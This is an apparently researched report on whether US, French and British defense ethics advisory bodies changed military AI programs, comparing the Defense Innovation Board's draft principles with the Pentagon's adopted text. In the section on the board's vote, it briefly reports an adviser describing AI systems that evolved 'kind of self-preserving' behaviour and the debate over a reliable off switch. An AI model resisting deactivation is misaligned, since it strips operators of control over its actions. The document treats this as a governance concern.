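# Have defense ethics advisory bodies changed military AI programs?

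## The advisory bodies and how to measure their influence

Defense ethics advisory bodies are committees, boards and panels that advise a defense ministry on the ethics of its weapons and technology. The ministry is free to ignore their advice. As armed forces adopted artificial intelligence (AI), ministers in several countries asked these bodies about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The ministers also asked about other military uses of AI and about human enhancement, which means changing a soldier's body or mind, for example with drugs or implants, to raise performance beyond the normal range.

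People disagree about whether the advice changed anything. The UK Ministry of Defence, on its page *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel*, says its panel's expertise "underpinned" the ministry's ethical principles for AI. Skeptics suspect legitimation, the use of expert advice to make an already chosen policy look acceptable without changing it. Both accounts can fit the same published policy, so any judgment of a body's influence depends largely on what the body could see and do, and on what counts as a change.

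### The US Defense Innovation Board

The Department of Defense used the Defense Innovation Board to bring the methods of technology companies into the Pentagon, and AI ethics was only one of the board's many assignments. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it until 2020. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Walter Isaacson of the Aspen Institute left at the same time, as ExecutiveGov reported in *Mark Sirangelo Succeeds Eric Schmidt as Defense Innovation Board Chair* (2020).

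The Department of Defense filed the Defense Innovation Board's *Charter* (2020) in April of that year, two months after adopting the five AI Ethical Principles, which were based on the board's proposals. Under the charter, the secretary of defense and two other senior officials appointed up to 20 members and chose the board's leaders from among them. Members needed a record in running large organizations, adopting or inventing technology, or academic research. The charter did not list expertise in ethics or the law of war as a qualification. A department official called the meetings, approved every agenda, and had to attend all of every meeting.

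The board had a general brief on innovation, and senior officials could add topics to it. The department's leaders requested the ethics study in this way, as the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* records, and they alone would decide what to do with the result. The board spent 15 months on the study, held two public listening sessions and received almost 200 pages of public comments. It also held a classified "red team" session, in which participants tested the draft principles against current intelligence about possible uses of AI in war. The session gave members some access to secret material, but they did not use it to examine a particular American weapon being prepared for deployment. The board's charter barred it from any involvement in individual purchases.

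The American body, the Defense Innovation Board, was the most open of the three. Federal law on advisory committees required it to announce its meetings and hold them in public unless a legal exemption applied, and it was still recording its sessions for the public in January 2025 (Defense Innovation Board, 2025). The department has since merged it with the older Defense Science Board to form the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board. The new board's *Charter* (2026) allows up to 40 members, who work on specific written tasks from the department's leaders and again have no role in individual procurements.

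### The French Defense Ethics Committee

France's Comité d'éthique de la défense was set up to deal with ethics from the start. Florence Parly, then minister for the armed forces, signed the order creating it in July 2019 and launched it on 10 January 2020. Under the order, the Ministère des Armées' *Arrêté ARM/SGA/DAJ/D2P/BDOD portant création du comité d'éthique de la défense* (2019), the minister appoints all 18 members for three-year terms, renewable once. The president must come from outside the ministry's active staff, and the vice-president is a general. The ministry's own chiefs nominate eight of the other members: the head of the armed forces nominates four, and the head of the arms procurement agency and the top administrator nominate two each.

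Bernard Pêcheur, a retired senior member of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has presided over the committee since its launch. The Ministère des Armées' *Liste des membres du comité d'éthique de la défense* includes a neurologist, a historian, a former head of a banking group, an air force colonel who once commanded a drone squadron, and an engineer who manages a unit inside the procurement agency. Members like the colonel and the engineer know how weapons programs run, but they also have careers in the institution they advise.

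The Comité d'éthique de la défense may take up a question if its president decides to. The founding terms of the American and British bodies did not give them this power. In practice, ministers have set much of the committee's program. Parly (2020), in *Lancement du comité d'éthique de la Défense*, assigned its first two subjects, enhanced soldiers and autonomous weapons, with deadlines for both. A minister also requested the opinion on soldiers' digital equipment and the later *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies by the French Armed Forces* (2025). Ministers therefore requested at least four of the seven opinions the committee had delivered by the end of 2025.

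Members may see classified information, and for the AI opinion they visited units that develop and use the technology. The founding order excludes questions directly tied to the conduct of operations. Meetings are closed, and the minister decides whether to publish an opinion. Pêcheur told French deputies that ministers had published all seven so far (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 27*, 2025). Pierre Bourgois, a researcher writing for IRSEM, the ministry's strategic research institute (2021), welcomed the committee's first opinion but stressed that it was purely consultative and guaranteed nothing for the future.

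### The British AI Ethics Advisory Panel

The British panel, which dates from 2021, was the closest to the officials it advised. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel Terms of Reference* named the ministry's most senior civil servant as chair. The second most senior, Paul Lincoln, was chair in January 2024, and the ministry's chief scientific adviser, Tim Dafforn, was chair by December 2025, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). Members joined by invitation only. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel Members* (2024) lists the chair, five senior officials and officers, and nine people from outside the ministry. The outside members ranged from an engineer at the arms company BAE Systems to Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons.

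The panel's remit was "principles, policies and frameworks", which leaves out individual projects. Its terms gave members no right to choose their own subjects, and a policy unit inside the ministry prepared the papers. The ministry expected each member to spend about two hours a quarter in meetings, which is too little time to examine a weapons program, even with full access.

The original terms also kept the minutes unpublished and barred outside members from disclosing what the panel discussed. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, obtained panel papers through a freedom of information request and published them with its article *Military AI* (2023). The following month, the ministry told members that it wanted to start publishing minutes (UK Ministry of Defence, *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, September 2023). A House of Lords committee then called for the release of the panel's terms,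 membership, agendas and minutes (Drone Wars UK, *Proceed with caution*, 2023). The ministry has since put the terms, a list of members and minutes online. According to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026), the ministry has now replaced the panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group".

### Where advice can enter a weapons program

In procurement, ministry officials write down what equipment the armed forces need, invite companies to bid, sign a contract, and pay as the company delivers. Advice costs least to follow while officials are still writing the requirements, because any new demand after the contract is signed means renegotiating price and schedule.

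Test and evaluation covers the trials and analysis a military uses to check that a system works and is safe, before and after fielding. An adviser can influence what testers measure, for example whether they count only hits or also how often an operator catches the machine's mistakes. States that belong to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also carry out a weapons review, which checks that a new weapon can be used lawfully. The Comité d'éthique de la défense addressed both testing and weapons reviews in its AI opinion, and asked for new checks whenever a system or its use changes. AI systems can change often, since a software update may alter a weapon's behavior years after delivery.

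Doctrine is the written guidance on how forces fight. For a given piece of equipment, it sets out the purpose, the conditions of use and who is responsible for the results. Advice can shape doctrine even after the hardware is finished, because a commander can forbid in doctrine what the machine is technically able to do. This protection is weaker than a limit built into the machine, because another commander can lift the ban without changing the hardware.

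The founding terms of the three bodies did not require a program to wait for an opinion at any of these points. Their advice could affect a weapon only if someone else acted on it, such as the official drafting a directive or the manager writing a contract.

### Four levels of influence

Advice can travel a short way into a ministry or a long way. Four levels, in rising order of strength, mark the distance:

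1. **Wording adopted.** The ministry repeats the advice in a speech, strategy or list of principles.
2. **A binding rule issued.** An order or directive tells staff that they must do something.
3. **Money, staff or contract terms committed.** Somebody now has the job, the budget or the legal duty to carry out the advice.
4. **A system redesigned, delayed or cancelled.** The weapon itself, or its delivery date, differs from the original plan.

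A ministry can reach any of these levels for reasons unrelated to the advice. Five checks help to distinguish the effect of advice from coincidence in each apparent success.

The first check is whether the change came after the advice, since an earlier change cannot be its result. A later change is only weak evidence of influence, because ministries issue new policies all the time and some will come after any given report. Shared wording is stronger evidence if it is distinctive. Many institutions in the field call their AI "responsible", but an unusual phrase or specific number that reappears in a directive probably came from a particular source.

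It also matters whether the ministry had already planned the change. In the speech that launched France's committee, Parly reaffirmed that France would never leave a life-or-death decision to a fully autonomous machine, and a few sentences later asked the members for their views on autonomous weapons. Their advice cannot have caused that refusal, but it could still have shaped the definitions, or the rules for the weapons that France does allow.

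The next sign of influence is that a ministry gave up money, time or military performance to make a change. Ministries have reason to avoid such losses, so the change is less likely to be only for show. Finally, a change should last. If a rule is dropped when the minister who signed it leaves, the advisory body's influence was brief.

In April 2025 the Pentagon ordered a 45-day review of its advisory committees, which amounted to a rough test of their influence. The Department of Defense's *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025) includes the review's questions. The offices sponsoring the committees had to report on the implementation of any recommendations, describe the benefits on a single page, and explain how the advice fitted the priorities of the president and the secretary. This is a flawed measure of influence because the sponsors were assessing their own committees,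 and because a committee that had talked the department out of a favored project would have scored badly on fit with those priorities.

### An invented example

Suppose a ministry is developing a small tracked ground robot armed with a machine gun. An operator marks an area on a map, and the software finds and fires on targets inside it without further approval. In March, an advisory body recommends a human confirmation step that would require the operator to look at a live picture of the target and press a key before each burst.

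That autumn the ministry publishes a strategy in which it promises that a person will confirm every attack. At this point, only the wording of policy has changed. A directive then makes a confirmation step a binding rule for all armed ground vehicles, but it does not fund the radio link needed to carry live video from the robot. When the ministry amends the contract to buy the link and funds a trial in which operators must pick out civilians among the targets, the advice has affected spending and contract terms. If the maker then rebuilds the firing circuit so that the gun cannot shoot without the key press, and delivery slips by a year, the system itself has changed.

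An investigator would check the program's requirements from January, two months before the advice. If they already include "operator consent before firing", the advisers did not originate the step, though they may have helped engineers who wanted it. The case for influence is much stronger if the January requirements have no such line and the amended contract repeats an odd detail from the advice, that the picture must be no more than two seconds old. It is stronger still if the army accepted a robot that fires more slowly and cannot fight when an enemy jams the link. The investigator would still need to rule out one other explanation, that the ministry's lawyers had demanded the same step in their weapons review.

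Three years later, a new minister wants faster weapons, and a software update lets the operator approve twenty targets with one key press. The directive is unchanged and the firing circuit still requires a key press, but nobody now looks at each target individually. Someone who read only the policy would wrongly conclude that the advice was still in effect.

### What the public record leaves out

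Stronger influence is harder to document because defense ministries publish their principles and many of their rules but are far more likely to keep contract terms, test results and design changes secret. According to Drone Wars UK, Britain's Ministry of Defence has refused to give any details of three Royal Air Force AI programs, Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether anyone's advice changed those programs.

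Redaction also makes influence harder to measure. In the April minutes in the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023), rows of plus signs cover whole passages. In one place they hide the name of a draft that an official was asking the panel to comment on. Without that name, a reader will struggle to match the draft to whatever the ministry later issued and compare the wording.

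Some advice is never written down. The British terms of reference invited members to comment on drafts outside the regular meetings, and the French committee deliberates in private. An adviser who talks an official out of a bad idea by telephone may achieve more than a published opinion does, yet leave no trace, so real successes could be missing from the record. But a ministry also has good reason to publicize the occasions when it took advice, and the French and British ministries controlled most of what was released. A lack of public information about a secret robot's firing circuit is weak evidence that advisers failed. The absence of a binding rule is stronger evidence, at least where a ministry normally publishes its rules.

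## What theories of influence and legitimation predict

Researchers who study how officials handle expert advice commonly distinguish three uses of it. In instrumental use, the advice changes a decision. In conceptual use, it changes how officials frame a problem, even if no particular decision changes. In symbolic use, it lends authority to a decision officials have already made. A defense ministry would probably set up its advisers differently in each case and treat their work differently afterward.

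### Three uses of expertise

AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarizes a 1979 paper in which the American sociologist Carol Weiss described several kinds of research use. Weiss, who had worked with the US government for years, thought people expected too much instrumental use, in which a study directly settles a decision. For a commissioned study to do this, officials must face a well-defined choice and have the power to make it. The choice must depend on missing information, and officials must know what is missing. The study must then supply that information clearly and in time, without offending strong political interests. Weiss concluded that studies occasionally changed decisions directly, but usually minor ones.

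Ethical advice on weapons meets few of these conditions. How much control a human should keep over an attack is partly a question of values, which more information cannot settle, and limits on a weapon often conflict with strong interests. By Weiss's reasoning, an advisory body is most likely to have instrumental influence on narrow matters, such as what an operator's screen should display.

Weiss thought conceptual use was much more common. *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* quotes an earlier article in which Weiss wrote that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems." *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, similarly says that the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles have developed the department's thinking but are not sufficient to guide practice from development through purchasing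 to operations.

*The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) distinguishes two symbolic uses of expertise. An organization can consult experts to raise its own standing or to support a policy that others oppose. Legitimation of a weapons policy is an example of the second use, although Boswell reserves the word "legitimizing" for the first.

Boswell argued that how an organization uses experts depends partly on how outsiders judge it. Organizations judged by their results need knowledge that improves those results, while organizations judged by what they say and decide gain from a visible commitment to research. A defense ministry is judged in both ways. Soldiers soon find out whether a missile works, but the public can rarely see how carefully the missile's software picks targets and has to rely on the ministry's statements. If Boswell is right, a ministry might act on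 advice about reliability because it wants working weapons, but use advice about moral limits mainly for show.

Boswell applied her theory to the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002 with the stated aim of supplying research to improve migration policy. She drew on nine interviews with officials, questionnaire responses from ten others, three of the network's meetings and its documents. The network published a study on the reception of asylum seekers after the relevant directive had taken effect. It expected to finish another, on the voluntary return of migrants, months after national governments had discussed the subject. Few Commission staff outside the team that ran the network knew its studies. Boswell deliberately picked a case in which she expected symbolic use, so her findings illustrate such use without measuring how common it is.

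Officials can also use experts to deflect blame when a policy fails. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, *The return of the expert* (Boswell, 2020) compared the British government's use of scientific advice to an insurance policy, because the government could blame the advice if things went wrong. A ministry could likewise blame an ethics panel's advice after an AI-guided strike killed civilians.

Officials who want only approval from an advisory committee may still end up giving it a part in making policy. In *The Fifth Branch*, the Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff examined the experts who advise American regulators on drugs, food and chemicals. She explains in *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science* that regulators need such support because their opponents pick the evidence apart, and the legitimacy of a decision then depends on rebuilding a plausible scientific case for it. But she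 also argues in *Expertise and Regulatory Science* that no fixed line separates science from policy, and that people draw the line in the course of giving advice. In military AI, someone has to decide whether "enough human control" is a technical matter for engineers or a political one for a parliament, and a committee that decides this helps make policy.

### The ethics-washing argument

Critics of the technology industry call one form of symbolic use "ethics washing". *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) describes how people have used the language of ethics to support deregulating technology companies or letting them regulate themselves. Critics object to insincerity, but they also fear that voluntary principles will replace enforceable law.

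Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, extended the argument to the Pentagon in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). A government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, or restrict or ban its use. Ochigame argues that technology companies promoted “ethical AI” because it kept restrictions and bans out of the discussion.

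Ochigame saw the same pattern in the Defense Innovation Board's proposals. The board included executives from Google, Microsoft and Facebook, and in Ochigame's reading it pressed the Pentagon to invest more in AI and adopt the kind of "ethical" systems such companies sell. The board called the Pentagon a "deeply ethical organization" and offered to extend its existing ethics to AI. Ochigame objected that this approach ruled out options such as banning the use of drones for targeted killing. The board also avoided the word "fairness", reasoning that the military seeks an unfair advantage, and accepted that some systems would be "justifiably biased" to better target enemy combatants.

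The remark about bias is weak evidence of bad faith, since the law of war requires armed forces to treat combatants and civilians differently. The argument from interests and omissions is stronger and gives a reason to suspect the board's advice. But it cannot show what the Pentagon did with that advice, because Ochigame was writing two months before the department adopted the principles. *AlphaGo’s Move 37*, a book chapter on military AI, reports that policy debate has since largely moved from whether to ban autonomous weapons to how to regulate them. Ochigame feared this shift, but ethics boards need not have caused it. Kamminga (2022) pointed out in *More Than a Bicycle Brake on a Missile* that the biggest military powers preferred guidelines, more research or the status quo.

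Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, worried that the principles the Pentagon adopted were "a bit of an ethics-washing project" and said that the word "appropriate" was open to many interpretations, Input's *Pentagon has new suggestions, er, guidelines for ethical AI* reported. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan defended the vagueness as a protection for the military. A vague rule gives commanders room to handle unforeseen situations, but it also makes a breach hard to prove.

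### How a public promise can bind

Even if officials adopt ethical language for show, it may constrain them later. Kamminga, who directs an ethics group at a research firm specializing in AI and defense, accepted that people might dismiss the Pentagon's principles as ethics washing. But Kamminga argued that because the department had committed to them publicly, it now had to report on progress and answer for any gap between its principles and its practice. An interviewee in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) thought that many of the people who developed the principles had wanted "cover", but still considered the principles useful if the department put them into practice.

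A promise binds a ministry only if someone outside it can see a breach and make officials answer for it, and only if the wording is specific enough to test. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) says on its public web page *Responsible AI* that the department does not develop or deploy AI unless it is aligned with the AI Ethical Principles. An auditor could test that claim by asking who checked each system, when, and what they found. A legislator would find it much harder to test a promise to use "appropriate" care.

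A ministry that adopts its advisers' vocabulary may bind itself more tightly or give itself an excuse to do less. *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles* (Kgomosotho, 2025) recounts how "meaningful human control" began as a specialist term among campaign groups and became a central norm in debates about military AI. Many governments adopted it, while others sharply disagreed. New terms can also weaken an existing duty. Kgomosotho objects to "bias mitigation" because human rights law requires states to eliminate discrimination, and the phrase suggests that reducing it is enough.

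Kamminga was not confident that the Pentagon would keep its commitment. In September 2022, the best effort Kamminga could find was a set of guidelines from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, and it was unclear whether these would slow anyone down. Kamminga wrote that AI ethics would have almost no restraining effect while countries thought only about military competition.

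### Predictions for defense advisory bodies

Researchers know much more about AI ethics in companies than in defense ministries. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng and Balayn, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of people working in industry. There appears to be no comparable research on how much defense ethics advisory bodies have influenced their ministries.

Recent studies of military AI have mostly examined ethical principles and law. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) counted almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law in the law and ethics section of JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 internal policy on dependable AI. They call this an imbalance and suggest that the volume and complexity of the legal questions might explain it. The ratio would also be consistent with ethics displacing law, but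 the ministry says that its ethical principles do not replace its legal duties.

Without direct studies, the predictions have to come from the theories. The table lists what an outsider should expect to see under each of the three uses.

| What to observe | Instrumental use | Conceptual use | Symbolic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | Before officials make the decisions in question | At any time, with effects years later | After public criticism, with the main decisions already made |
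| Remit | Covers live programs or rules that officials are drafting | Covers broad questions and definitions | Covers public principles and stays away from programs |
| Departure from existing policy | Advisers ask for changes, and the ministry makes some it had not planned | Advisers raise new questions, which officials later ask themselves | Advisers mostly confirm current policy, and the ministry ignores the rest |
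| Follow-up | Someone checks what the ministry did and records failures | Nobody can easily track the effect | The ministry announces that it accepts the advice and does not check |
| Loss of the political audience | Officials keep using the advice | The advisers' ideas outlast the body | The ministry loses interest in both |

When a body was founded is the least useful of these signs. Boswell expects organizations to turn to experts in unstable times, whatever their purpose. The Defense Innovation Board began its ethics study in 2018, the year Google employees protested against their company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program. The Pentagon may have wanted to calm its critics, or realized that it lacked answers it would soon need. A more useful sign is whether advice arrived while officials could still use it.

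Remits are also ambiguous evidence. The American and British defense departments may have kept their advisers away from individual programs because they wanted harmless advice or because they wanted to protect secrets. Advisers who never see a weapon can also still change the directive that governs it.

Agreement between advisers and a ministry reveals little about their influence, because advisers may leave out whatever they expect officials to reject. Requests that the ministry does not want reveal more, because an outsider can see whether officials gave way, explained their refusal or stayed silent.

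A ministry that intends to use advice needs to know whether staff carried it out, while one that wants only the endorsement needs nothing more after publication. In 2023 Lord Browne asked Professor Taddeo of the British panel, at a House of Lords committee, whether she was comfortable serving when outsiders could not learn what the advice was or what effect it had. Taddeo replied that these were very good questions and that the ministry should address them, according to Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee* (2023).

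Boswell also expects an organization that wants to raise its standing to publicize its use of experts, while one that simply needs their knowledge has no particular reason to. Drone Wars UK reported that the British panel's independent members repeatedly asked for openness. The ministry's early refusal fits symbolic use, since it got credit for consulting experts without letting anyone compare their advice with its policy. However, defense ministries also keep many harmless documents secret.

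The political audience for military AI ethics includes voters, legislators, allies and the technology companies whose help the armed forces want. Interviews with AI companies in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) suggest that the companies no longer needed much persuasion. Nearly all the interviewees discussed ethics, but none called the Pentagon's military use of AI an absolute "deal breaker". Some were unfamiliar with the department's principles, so the principles can hardly have reassured them. If the department had taken up ethics mainly to win over companies, it had less reason to continue by then. Yet a new minister might also close a useful body out of hostility to its advice, so closure alone does not prove that the body was for show. An investigator would need to check whether the rules, staff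 and tests that followed from its advice also disappeared.

### Why one body can serve both purposes

Officials often want approval and help at the same time. When the Pentagon issued its plan for Responsible AI in 2022, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks said the department had to improve its military capabilities and build confidence among troops, the public and international partners, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022). Wanting both is not suspicious, because public trust is worth having and a ministry may earn it by building safer systems.

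Different people in a ministry can also want different things from the same advisers. At the European Commission, Boswell found that the staff who ran the migration network stressed its value to policymaking, while senior managers were more interested in research that supported their preferred policies. At first the Commission mainly wanted the network to be scientifically respectable, but around 2004 and 2005 it began, at least in its public statements, to choose topics that would help with upcoming decisions. In a defense ministry, a minister might create a panel to quiet critics, and an official might later use it to fix a bad draft.

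Legitimation can even give advisers some power. A panel's approval does little to legitimate a program unless outsiders believe its members are free to withhold it. Members who can resign or object in public can therefore ask for something in return. The British panel's original confidentiality rule weakened this pressure.

The most useful observations are hard to explain under one of the accounts. A ministry that wanted only approval would have no reason to accept an unwelcome limit on a weapon, pay for it and tell nobody. A ministry that wanted help with a decision would not ask for advice after making it. Conceptual use should appear in work that isn't meant to impress anyone, such as an internal test plan whose author has never met the advisers but sorts the weapon's failures into the categories they proposed.

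## The Defense Innovation Board and Pentagon policy

Anyone can compare the Defense Innovation Board's advice with Pentagon policy word by word, because both are public. The board published its proposed AI principles in October 2019. Four months later, the Pentagon published the version it adopted. The Pentagon has also released two versions of its directive on autonomous weapons, one from before the board's work and one from after.

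### Project Maven and the 2018 request

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses AI to pick out objects in images and video so that analysts can find them faster. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), calls it a flagship AI project. Google was one of the contractors. In the spring of 2018, thousands of its employees signed a letter against the work, and in June the company decided not to renew its contract. In July, the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board for a set of AI ethics principles.

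The dates and the reasons people gave for the project both suggest that the protest influenced the request. The Defense Innovation Board wanted to rebuild the department's ties with universities and companies, which it thought had weakened over thirty years. The principles were also meant to reassure potential partners in Silicon Valley, according to Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019). Defense Daily's *Pentagon Adopts New Ethical Principles For Artificial Intelligence* reported that when the Pentagon adopted its version, officials saw a chance to work more with companies outside the traditional arms industry.

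But the department needed principles for other reasons too. In August 2018 a new defense law made a senior official responsible for developing ethical and legal policies on military AI. In the AI strategy it summarized for the public in February 2019, the department promised "guiding principles" for lawful and ethical use. By the time the board reported, the Pentagon had committed to having principles, so the board's advice mattered mainly for their content.

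### Fifteen months of consultation

Schmidt, the board's chair, gave the study to its science and technology subcommittee. Heather Roff, an outside expert attached to the board for the project, wrote the text with the subcommittee's members. They held expert meetings at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford between January and April 2019. The board canceled the public session at Harvard because a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes the legally required notice.

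Supporters and critics of military AI submitted written comments. The Department of Defense's *Public Comments* (2019) lists the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Arms Control Association and several academics, along with people from the arms company Raytheon and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton.

Pentagon officials had more regular access to the drafters than any of these outsiders did. Starting in August 2018, a working group from about 25 defense organizations met monthly to help the board. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civil servants later "cross-examined" the draft. The board reported that their comments helped it protect the ethical use of AI "without compromising mission effectiveness."

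The board's meetings with officers made its advice more practical, since officers could point out rules that would fail in the field. The meetings also let the department shape the advice before receiving it, which must explain some of the later agreement between the board's text and the Pentagon's.

### The vote and the off switch

The board met at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019 to vote on five principles and 12 recommendations. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) lists 12 voting members, five of whom dialed in. The AI principles had half an hour on the agenda, and most of the discussion "swirled around the 'off switch question'".

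Danny Hillis, a co-founder of the technology company Applied Invention, found that AI systems he had built evolved behavior their designers could not easily predict. He described some of it as "kind of self-preserving", according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check*. He wanted a reliable off switch that a human operator could use and that could also work automatically.

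The draft required the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that showed unintended behavior. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, some members argued that this left too much to chance, and the board compromised on "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". Under this wording, an automatic cutoff would satisfy the principle even if no person could stop the system. In a footnote, the board explained that the military already uses some systems without AI that nobody can switch off or call back after a certain point, and that a higher standard for AI could constrain the department.

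Every member voted in favor. The public comment period came after the vote. Speakers had two minutes each, and the rules did not allow board members to answer.

### The board's ties to industry

Ochigame had objected that the board's technology executives stood to gain from its advice. Inside Defense noted that Schmidt was still a technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent company, when the Pentagon adopted the principles. The board also had a stake in the Pentagon's own AI bureaucracy. According to CSET's *Ethical AI standards for DoD unveiled at Georgetown*, Schmidt said at Georgetown that the board had played "a little bit of a role" in suggesting the Joint AI Center (JAIC). The board made JAIC, which was then leading the Pentagon's adoption of AI, responsible for four of the 12 recommendations.

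The board answered such criticism by pointing to its openness, noting that it had consulted more than 100 experts, including human rights lawyers and arms control activists. This shows that critics had a hearing, but not that they changed the text.

Passages that go against the industry's interests are better evidence of independence. In its supporting document, the board warned that the government protects some defense suppliers from liability when their products harm third parties, and that the protection might encourage them to take more risks with AI. A board that cared only about its members' companies would have had little reason to mention this. But none of its 12 recommendations would change the practice, and the board promised that its principles would not "restrict the Department's capabilities."

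Morgan Dwyer of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, saw a conflict between the board's AI ethics principles and its earlier study of military software. In that study, the board had urged the Pentagon to maximize speed and to replace strict requirements with lists of desired features. In CSIS's *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation* (2019), Dwyer asked whether the ethics principles would be strict requirements or just more desired features, and how programs could keep enough records to make AI traceable without slowing down. The board left the Pentagon to settle these conflicts.

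### From the board's text to the department's

The Pentagon announced its AI Ethical Principles on 24 February 2020. GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* called them "just about identical" to the board's list. Comparing that list with the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* shows that officials kept the five headings but rewrote every sentence beneath them.

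| Principle | Board, October 2019 | Department, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for development, deployment, use "and outcomes" | "DoD personnel" exercise appropriate judgment "and care" and remain responsible for development, deployment and use |
| Equitable | Take steps to "avoid unintended bias" that would inadvertently harm people | Take steps to "minimize unintended bias", with no mention of harm |
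| Traceable | AI engineering is advanced enough for "technical experts" to understand the systems | Systems are developed and deployed so that "relevant personnel" understand them |
| Reliable | A well-defined "domain of use", with lifelong testing of safety, security and "robustness" | Well-defined "uses", with lifelong testing of safety, security and "effectiveness" |
| Governable | Ability to avoid "unintended harm or disruption", and "human or automated" shutdown after "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Ability to avoid "unintended consequences", and to shut down systems that show "unintended behavior" |

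On bias, the department changed the board's "avoid" to "minimize". The new word is more realistic, because a system that learns from data will almost always have some bias, but it also makes failure harder to prove. The department also removed the condition that the bias must harm someone, so its duty covers more cases than the board's version but requires less in each.

Deleting "outcomes" could matter more in practice. If an AI system mistook a bus for a military truck even though its developers, testers and operators had all followed the rules, someone would still be responsible for the result under the board's wording. The department's wording leaves room to argue that everyone had met their responsibilities.

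The department also dropped "human or automated" and "escalatory" from the last principle, so its shutdown clause is close to the board's draft as it stood before members amended it at Georgetown. The practical loss is smaller than it looks, because "unintended behavior" includes behavior that escalates a conflict and the board's compromise never guaranteed a human-operated off switch.

But the adopted principle no longer mentions the danger that worried the board. The board's supporting document described opposing AI systems reacting to each other too fast for leaders to find a diplomatic way out. It suggested limits on how much force a system could use, extra layers of authorization, and automatic halts like those that stop trading when a stock market falls. Nothing in the adopted text suggests these measures.

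Some of the edits made the principles stronger. Shanahan, the general who directed JAIC, argued that "relevant personnel" covers more people than "technical experts", according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). A commander who has to rely on a system also needs to understand it. The department also replaced the board's "should" with "will" throughout. Shanahan said that lawyers had made most of the changes and had kept "the spirit and intent" of the board's advice. His claim is fair for traceability, but less so for responsibility and shutdown.

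The announcement included no way to enforce the principles on companies. According to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020), Shanahan told reporters that the department was considering "non-obligatory language in contracts" and was not proposing enforcement at first. At this point the board had influenced wording, the lowest of the four levels.

### The 2021 memorandum and the 2022 plan

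Under President Biden, the Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed the principles adopted by the previous administration. Deputy Secretary Hicks's memorandum of 26 May, addressed to senior leaders, military commanders and agency directors, set six areas of work for Responsible AI: governance, warfighter trust, products and acquisition, requirements, a wider "ecosystem" of partners, and the workforce.

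In June 2022 the department followed with a 47-page plan, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*. It divided the six areas into 64 tasks and assigned each to an office. Every major part of the department was to have a lead official for Responsible AI. FCW reported that these officials had a year to send the CDAO their best examples of AI use, their systems' failures, and methods of reducing risk. Sharing failures across the department could help keep one service from repeating another's mistake.

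According to GAO, choosing or hiring the lead officials was one of the first tasks the department completed. By then the board's principles had led to jobs with specific duties, which is the third level of influence. However, the plan required each part of the department to find its own people and resources, and in October 2026 GAO was still reporting workforce problems.

### Directive 3000.09

In 2012, long before it asked the board for advice, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which sets binding rules on autonomous weapons for the whole department. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must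 approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) also required realistic testing, more testing after changes, and clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off. The board called the 2012 rule on human judgment "a standard to continue using" and built its own first principle around the rule's wording.

The department replaced the directive in January 2023. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the senior review works as follows:

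1. **Classify the weapon.** Officials ask whether it counts as an autonomous weapon system. If it can attack only targets that an operator has selected, it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.
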